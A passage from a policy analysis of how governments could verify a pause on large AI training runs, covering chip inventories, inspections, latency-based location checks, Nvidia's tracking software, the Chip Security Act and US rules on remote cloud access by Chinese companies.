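|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.003% | 0.0007% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 0.03% | 0.007% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 0.3% | 0.07% |

The count's margin of error has to be even smaller than these percentages, because inspectors need to distinguish a real shortfall from ordinary error. Suppose they want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a shortfall and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the standard error has to be below the shortfall divided by 3.3. To detect 3,250 missing H100s, it would have to be under 1,000, or 0.002 per cent of 50 million. Today's public estimates are thousands of times too rough. Inspectors can use them to decide which companies and countries to start with, but to exclude a forbidden run, someone has to count chips one by one.

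Inspectors at a few packaging plants could record each new chip's serial number before it leaves, so the count of new chips would start from zero. Chips already in use are harder to count because they may have changed owners several times, lost their labels or ended up as spare parts. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 Nvidia A100s before October 2022, though this is among its least certain figures for legal purchases. Those chips amount to only 62,000 H100-equivalents, a tiny part of the world's stock, but they could complete 19 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP each in 90 days. Inspectors would therefore have to count old chips, even though recent sales are so much larger that Epoch can reasonably neglect them when it measures the industry's growth.

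To find old chips, the verifier could require sellers and owners to declare them separately, then investigate any differences between the two lists. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. An amnesty or a buyback could bring in chips whose owners fear punishment for how they got them. Repair shops could also report the chips they handle. If 20 of 1,000 reported chips are not on any list, about 2 per cent of the chips in ordinary use are probably missing from the inventory. But a government hiding a cluster would keep its chips away from these shops, so this method would underestimate the number of deliberately hidden chips, which matter most.

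Epoch estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, so the problem shrinks with time. But an owner who runs them gently or has plenty of spares may keep some working longer, and better training methods will make each surviving chip more useful.

### A registry

The least disruptive design is a registry that lists every chip's serial number, model, owner and location. Owners would report each sale, move and retirement. A national registry could start soonest, and the United States could build one by adding serial numbers and domestic sales to the monthly reports that BIS already collects. That registry would help enforce export controls and domestic law, but China would have no reason to trust it. An international registry would need entries from both governments and inspectors to check them.

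The database would cost little to store. At a thousand characters per chip, records for the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Scanning the chips would also be manageable. If they sat in eight-chip servers and each inspector scanned one server a minute for six hours a day, 200 days a year, about 35 inspectors could finish in a year, not counting travel. But inspectors would also have to test hardware to catch dummies like those in the Super Micro case, which would take far longer.

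Companies will object that the registry would expose confidential business information. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, and an exact count by site would tell competitors where it is expanding. A list of users would also reveal contracts, since companies can use chips they don't own. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents but owned very few of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each government could keep its detailed list at home and give the others only a hash of every entry. Inspectors could then ask to see randomly chosen entries and check them against the hashes to detect any changes. Other governments would still learn roughly how many chips there are, but a pause cannot work without that number.

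Military chips are harder to inventory because a government may refuse to say how many it has or where they are. The obvious compromise is to exempt a fixed number, but for the verifier this has the same effect as leaving that many chips unaccounted for. An exemption for 10,000 H100s would permit a secret run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP every 90 days. Inspectors could check exempted chips less intrusively, for instance by sealing them in place or limiting their connections, but they would still have to know that the chips exist.

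### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would go further than a registry. A larger cluster anywhere else would break the rules regardless of its origin or use, so inspectors would not need to establish either. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty provides for continuous verification at declared sites. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off, and the inspectors check that they stay off. The article allows different treatment for sites that are sensitive for national security, and under an accompanying note, inspectors should see no more than they need.

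Much of the world's computing power is already in large data centres, but moving the rest would be expensive. By Epoch's figures, 15 million H100-equivalents draw about 10 gigawatts, or roughly 20 with cooling and other equipment. If a tenth of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 had to move, the new sites would need about 2.7 gigawatts. Hospitals and companies that keep their data on their own servers for legal reasons would have to send it elsewhere or make do with very small clusters.

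Scher and Thiergart also see an advantage in concentrating chips in fewer countries, because fewer governments would then have to agree to inspections. Countries without chips would have to trust the hosts not to cut them off. Concentration would also let a host break the agreement openly in less time. A host that expelled the inspectors from a site with a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in seven hours. A country with the same number of chips spread across a hundred unconnected sites would need longer to organise such a run.

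### Limiting production

A government could also stop the stock of chips from growing. Suppose factories make another 33 million H100-equivalents in a year and 0.1 per cent of them go unregistered. Those 33,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. With production capped at 5 million, the same failure rate would add only 5,000, and a complete halt would add none unless someone was running a secret factory. Inspectors could use a halt to finish counting the old chips before new ones arrived. Governments might then let an owner buy a new chip only in exchange for a dead one, which would also prove to inspectors that the old chip was out of use.

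Halting AI chip production would cost far more than a registry. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and servers was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and its suppliers and customers would lose business too. A halt would also restrict inference, which a training pause is supposed to allow, unless factories could switch to chips that are useful only for inference.

A halt would also freeze the current distribution of computing power, in which the United States has about seven times as much as China. The US government might like that, but China would have little reason to close its chip factories unless the United States retired some of its chips. A cap that let China catch up would avoid this objection but would probably lose support in Congress.

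## Checking where a chip is after delivery

An inventory of AI chips starts going out of date as soon as it is complete, because owners sell chips, move them and replace broken ones. Verifiers can keep it accurate by visiting the chips or by measuring signals the chips send over the internet. A visit can establish far more than signals can, but it is slow and expensive. Signals are cheap and can arrive every day, but only from chips that their owners leave connected.

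### What inspectors do on site

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes an inspection step by step. The owner first sends the inspectors a floor plan, shipping records and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors pick chips at random from the list and look for them in the racks. Without a reliable list, they can judge only whether the building holds roughly the right number of chips. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres it has approved under one special programme, but its ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventories.

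A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence of a chip's identity, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. Manufacturers store a secret key inside recent AI chips, which provides stronger evidence. An inspector can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key, and then use the manufacturer's records to confirm which chip produced the signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, because that is quicker, and then using the keys for confirmation.

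The inspector should first disconnect the server from outside networks, since a dummy chip could otherwise pass the random number to the real chip in another country. A timed calculation is also worthwhile, because a cheap processor with a stolen key would not finish a known set of multiplications in the time a working H100 is known to take.

Seals can save inspectors from repeating these tests. One common type is a loop of optical fibre through a door or lid. Its cut ends form a random pattern, which the inspector photographs and compares at the next visit. Seals work well on chips in storage but badly on busy servers, because technicians have to open the servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and technicians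 would break more than one seal a day on average. If the owner falsely reported 450 working chips as broken, they would be more than enough for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP.

Cameras can watch a site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and some nuclear sites could add laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items. Owners might replace a video feed with an AI-generated one, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that each camera be in view of another and sign its own footage. For sites without fixed cameras, an employee can carry one through the building while the inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check below a physical visit.

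BIS could also ask owners to send it the chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a version in which BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or consulate. The inspectors would not have to travel, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so meeting the deadline would not prove that a chip was in Malaysia when the request came. Owners would also have to use an established courier, which makes cheating harder because the courier records where it collected the parcel.

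### How many chips to check

The formula for catching a training run by random inspection also works for finding missing or fake chips. If 1 per cent of the chips on the list are missing or fake, the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is log(1 − 0.95) ÷ log(1 − 0.01), or about 300. For a given share, the size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as effective in a country with ten million chips as at a site with 50,000. But a fixed number of missing or fake chips is a smaller share of a larger stock, so finding one takes more checks.

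| Missing or fake | Total on the list | Share | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 3,250 | 50 million | 0.0065% | 46,000 |
| 325 | 50 million | 0.00065% | 461,000 |

If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, the third row would require 46 inspectors and the last row 461. But finding one missing chip proves little, because some chips will have broken or been misplaced. With 50 million chips and an annual replacement rate of 0.45 per cent, owners would remove 225,000 a year for ordinary reasons. Unless owners report nearly all of these removals, inspectors will keep finding discrepancies that have nothing to do with a forbidden run.

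The formula assumes that every chip on the list has the same chance of selection. An owner who chose the sample would choose genuine chips, making the result meaningless. Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the list rather than the racks, because a chip that has gone to China is no longer in the racks. A second sample, drawn from the racks, can reveal chips that nobody declared.

If cheats replace whole servers, inspectors are more likely to find a fake by spreading their checks across many servers than by testing every chip in a few. When 1 per cent of servers are fake, testing all eight chips in 38 servers (304 checks) gives a 32 per cent chance of finding one, while testing one chip in each of 300 servers gives a 95 per cent chance.

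If inspectors came every January, an owner could still remove 3,250 H100s in February, finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP by May and then return the chips. To counter this, inspectors can visit unannounced several times a year or get evidence from the chips themselves between visits.

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating AI chips because data centres block much of the signal and a transmitter can imitate it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead favours measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, which is much less precise but harder to fake. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* also recommends this method. GeoComply sells location checks and could profit if the law required them, but IAPS, which had no product to sell, had already reached the same conclusion.

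The check starts at a trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server. The server sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server records the time this takes. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

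maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 150 kilometres between the server and the chip. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, cannot answer a server in Singapore in under about 17 milliseconds. In practice it needs at least 26, because light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore, could answer in a few milliseconds. If a valid answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server and cannot be in mainland China.

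A slow answer could mean that the chip is far away or that its connection is poor, so owners have to show that their chips are close to an approved server. Each server's measurement limits the chip to a circle on the map, and with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies converting delay into distance as one of the main technical difficulties, because networks and chips add delays of their own.

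Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheater could use a fast private line to make a chip appear closer to the verifier's server than it is. Suppose a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore normally takes 40 milliseconds, and the verifier uses that speed to estimate distances. A private line that cut the time to 26 milliseconds would make the chip seem only 1,700 kilometres from Singapore. Basing the estimate on the speed of light prevents this, but the verifier then needs servers close to the declared sites, because distant servers would rule out too few other locations.

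### Servers, keys and connections

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could locate chips with good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price in the Earthmade case, $12.5 million would buy about 360 H100s, so cost is a weak argument against the method. Someone has to protect the servers, because a cheat who controlled one could report false times.

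The secret keys are more vulnerable. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. The owner could then put the key in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The paper proposes identifying chips by tiny differences in their hardware, which are harder to copy. This method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes better physical protection for the keys, but this protection would have to be built into new chips.

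Even when everything works, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which is mostly what export controls require. But inspectors enforcing a pause need to know which building a chip is in, and that accuracy is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A landmark server inside the building would help, because the measurement can be very precise over such a short distance. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another check, in which servers regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there, so a thief would have to move the whole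 group.

A chip that doesn't reply could be anywhere. It may be broken, in a box, switched off, or training a forbidden model on a network with no outside connection. If a country had a million H100s and 99 per cent of them replied, 10,000 would still be unaccounted for. The rules would have to treat a missing reply as a reason for a visit, and owners would have to report broken chips promptly. The reply time also doesn't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. Finding that out requires other checks on the workload.

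Chips also send no signals in transit, when most of the alleged smuggling took place. US authorities have therefore hidden trackers in some shipments. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had put trackers in the packaging of selected Dell and Super Micro servers, and sometimes inside the servers. Trackers can help investigators follow a suspicious delivery and build a criminal case, but they are more practical for a few shipments than for millions of chips. Smugglers can also remove them, and according to Reuters some resellers were already looking for them.

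Public tests of the delay method are still small. Avellar and Grunewald mention a working but rudimentary version for the H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented cloud machine, using internet measurement points with published coordinates. The reply times were consistent with the machine's true location and ruled out 9 of 11 decoy data centres around the world. One of the 169 measurement points that responded gave a time that was physically impossible for its listed coordinates, which were probably wrong, so the analysis discarded it. A single error like this could matter much more with only a handful of landmark servers. An owner trying to cheat would also be a harder test than a list of decoys.

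### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends data about the chips to an online service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to find faults and use the chips efficiently, and a smuggler had no reason to install it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the company told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

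Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the software. BIS could then use the results in audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

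Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch estimated that Nvidia had sold about 6.8 million chips of its two main generations outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 would be around 1.5 per cent of them. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not announced a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for customers who refuse. The software works with the H100's generation, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), only the two newer generations can prove their identity with a key. For the older chips, BIS would depend on a program running on a computer the customer controls.

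Making the software compulsory would still have some value. A front company that sent its servers to China would have to explain why none of them was reporting, and BIS would not have to wait months for a visit to discover the problem. This works only if someone outside Nvidia can see which servers are not reporting and can act on that information.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, and others introduced it in May 2025. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring the idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

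*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a draft from August, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism that permits location verification" on AI chips for data centres. A chip would need the mechanism before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country, so the rule would cover an old chip if its foreign owner resold it. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

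The draft allows the mechanism to be a signal from the chip, regular inspections or, under certain conditions, an American company's certification that it still controls all its chips. The Commerce Department could not use the law to require special tracking hardware or a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely. It could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry of exports. The drafters had not settled the record provision, and the text contains a question about what record they mean.

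The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, also included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed for the final package on 3 December, and that negotiators had made few changes. As of early December, Congress has not passed the package and the final text is not public, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

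The Act would improve an inventory of chips outside the United States, but like today's export records, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

### The dispute over back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could verify chips' locations. According to Infobae, he has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's own software is better evidence. The company already requires location checks for some customers, so it can hardly claim they are impossible, although checks that resist a determined cheat are harder to build.

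Nvidia has also argued that the checks are unnecessary. In October it called known diversion "insignificant" compared with China's existing computing power, Infobae reports. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a quarter of the computing power inside China, though the range is very wide. Nvidia's chief executive has since acknowledged the smuggling.

Nvidia objects on security grounds, saying its chips should contain no back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system), kill switches or spyware. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill rules out any requirement for a kill switch. A function that only signs random numbers gives outsiders no control over a chip, but it adds software that could contain mistakes. Huizenga's draft would have the Commerce Department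 study whether new mechanisms create vulnerabilities.

Beijing's suspicion is broader. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and neither side published evidence that would settle the matter. Chinese customers already depend on software updates from an American company and have no simple way to confirm what an update does. Location checks add little to that risk but make customers more aware of it.

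Foster's plans give Beijing another reason for concern. He intends to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. If a chip stopped working when Washington withdrew its licence, that would be very close to a kill switch. The Chip Security Act's ban on kill switches would not prevent Congress from passing such a law later.

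Distrust could reduce Nvidia's sales, which is a reasonable commercial objection. Foreign buyers have few alternatives while Huawei's output is so small, but they will have more as Chinese production grows. Supporters of the bill expect it to offset some of the lost sales, because officials who can check where chips are may approve larger exports faster.

A pause would require China and the United States each to accept checks on chips at home. Publishing the chips' software would let both governments look for back doors, and each could run landmark servers near the other's data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes a more private arrangement, in which the chip measures its own distance from a server and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Huawei would have to build keys comparable to Nvidia's into its chips, and Chinese inspectors would have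 to be able to test the keys in Nvidia's chips in Texas.

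## Rented computing and remote use

A location check can confirm that an AI chip is in Malaysia while a company in Beijing is using it to train a model. The chip hasn't moved or changed owner, so an inventory could be fully correct and inspectors would still know nothing about the training run.

### How to train a model on someone else's chips

The developer signs a contract with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet. Some providers, known as neoclouds, specialise in buying Nvidia's chips and renting them to AI developers. For a large training run, the developer usually reserves a whole cluster for weeks or months. It uploads its data and code, and its engineers start the job remotely. The cluster saves copies of the weights during training, and the developer downloads the last copy at the end.

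The files are small enough to send over an ordinary commercial connection. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in 13 hours. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight and downloads over the same line in under half an hour. The developer then has the finished model at home and can cancel the contract.

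AI developers commonly rent chips, and OpenAI does nearly all its work on chips owned by other companies. Under a pause, the customer's country would not matter. But inspectors who knew only who owned the chips could not add up one developer's computing across several data centres.

### What Chinese companies rent

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a late 2025 Financial Times report summarised in ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*. They leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators, which US rules appeared to allow, and did more of this after Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. DeepSeek was an exception, and trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled. When adapting models for Chinese customers involved personal data,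 companies had to do that work in China, because Chinese law restricts sending such data abroad.

The most disputed case concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of using Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. News reports differ on what he claimed. According to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), he said Moonshot had acquired the servers and was probably training models on them. According to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*, he claimed the company had remote access through a facility in Thailand.

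The difference matters legally because selling such servers to a Chinese-owned company in Thailand already required a US licence, while renting them out appeared to be legal. Neither report cites evidence that an outsider could check. Moonshot did not comment at the time, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless, according to MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026). Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Some analysts doubted that this alone could explain K3, because Fable had been public for only a short time.

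Moonshot kept looking for chips abroad and tried to rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe, according to people who spoke to CNBC, though none of them said it had signed a deal. One said the talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to run its models for users, and a third knew of interest in using them for training. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 of them would amount to about 18,000 H100-equivalents. They could perform more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and the contract alone would not show whether Moonshot was using them to train models or to serve users.

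Moonshot signed a $150 million contract in Indonesia for a cluster of Nvidia B300s. It dropped the deal after BIS issued the November 2026 rule, according to a report by The Information cited in The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price, $75 million, in advance, compared with the typical 15 per cent. Infobae explains that providers and their lenders ask Chinese customers for more money up front in case Washington bans the arrangement. Moonshot's willingness to pay that much in advance suggests how scarce the chips are in China. Beijing has worsened the shortage by blocking imports of H200s to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

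ChinaTalk's rough estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents rented abroad is still the best available figure for the total, and is over twice its central estimate for smuggled chips. The rental estimate predates the November 2026 rule, and one cancelled contract is too little evidence to predict how far the total will fall.

### How the law treated rented computing

In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A company could therefore rent a computer to a customer who was not allowed to buy it. This mattered much less in 2009, when few people foresaw that a few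 months on a rented cluster could produce a powerful AI model.

The first serious attempt to identify cloud customers came in January 2024, when BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who owned them. Both would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, a duty that came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It would have covered a Chinese company that rented chips in Texas, but not one that rented them from an independent Malaysian provider.

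Congress tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The Senate had not voted on it by early November. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

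The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead and published its own rule in November, although the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) WilmerHale takes the unusual authorship as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

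### Section 744.24, step by step

The new control on rented computing is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5 ("restricted companies"). Anyone who sends AI chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. BIS will judge applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

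BIS did not say how many chips this means, so National Law Review worked it out:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is strict by the standards of earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence. A cluster of 8,000 B200s, the size one of CNBC's sources mentioned in the Moonshot case, would be 24 times the new threshold.

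**Linked data centres.** BIS adds up capacity across data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a restricted company's chips between two of them. The data centres can be far apart, because the link can be digital. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to restricted companies from the rest.

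**Parent companies and intermediaries.** A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as restricted, as it already does when it buys chips. The rule also covers computing that someone else uses for a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, it applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company, helps train one or supplies one to it. Taken literally, the last of these could cover a Singapore firm that rents chips to run a chatbot for a Chinese retailer.

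**What a supplier must find out.** In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. It must find out how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give BIS that information. The checks must show whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. They must go beyond asking for the parent company's address, and BIS wants them to catch restructurings and spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

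The suppliers may have difficulty getting this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their existing contracts may not entitle them to it. A neocloud may rent to a software company that resells the capacity to someone else, and the server supplier has no contract with either customer.

**Later changes of use.** Suppose a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and rents 1,000 of them to a Beijing company a year later. BIS treats the change as a transfer within Thailand, although the chips don't move. The data centre needs a licence for it, even if the current operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)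 explains. But BIS will usually depend on the operator to report the change, since nothing crosses a border.

**Recommender systems.** An exporter does not need a licence under section 744.24 if restricted companies use the computing only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. One example is the system ByteDance uses to choose the next video on TikTok. The exporter must still report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

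This exemption is hard to check because it depends on what the chips compute, and the same chips can train a language model. If a company rented 20,000 H100s for recommendations and secretly used them for training, it could complete a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A report from the exporter would not reveal this, so BIS would need technical evidence of the workload or a witness inside the company.

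**Existing operators.** Data centres that already provided this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition these licences would lift or expressly define "significant" computing power, although BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Operators have a strong reason to apply if they plan to buy more Nvidia chips, but less reason if they don't. Under a pause, a grace period like this would be a serious mistake unless training stopped on the first day, because a customer with a large cluster could use the 90 days to finish its training run.

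### Staying under the threshold

A restricted company can rent 757 H100s from one data centre without triggering section 744.24, provided that no other restricted company rents there. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform

757 × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

in 90 days. That is more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. In about five months, the same chips could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. The threshold is therefore low for a trade rule but too high to enforce the strictest proposals for a pause.

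It also doesn't account for time. A company that rented 5,000 H100s for a week would be at almost seven times the threshold but perform only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half as much as the company with 757 H100s for 90 days. A pause would need to limit total computation as well as the number of chips.

The more serious problem is that BIS counts chips by data centre rather than by customer. Two Beijing companies that each rent 400 H100s in the same building together exceed the threshold, but one company can rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without exceeding it at any of them.

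| Unlinked providers | H100s rented in total | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 757 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3,785 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 7,570 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 43 | 32,551 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

These totals overstate what the company could put into a single model. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates every few seconds, which is impractical between distant sites. But developers have methods that need much less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. For a model with 70 billion weights, each exchange would send about 140 gigabytes, which would take roughly two minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because one provider's chips can generate attempts at a task and send them as text to another provider's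 chips, which adjust the weights.

If the customer joined ten sites into one training run, BIS might argue that they had become linked data centres. But the ten providers could be competitors with no contact, and none would know about the other nine contracts. Each could honestly tell its chip supplier that it was below the threshold. A company could also rent through subsidiaries or friendly firms that hide their connection to it, which is why ownership checks matter so much.

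### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS presents section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now also says that this requirement always covered cases in which a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing. It invites companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Companies that relied on the 2009 advice may have been breaking the law for three years without knowing it.

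The National Law Review ridicules this, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data centres contestable. WilmerHale's more basic objection is that BIS has acted without a new law that it apparently thought it needed to control remote access. BIS had supported such a law, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it.

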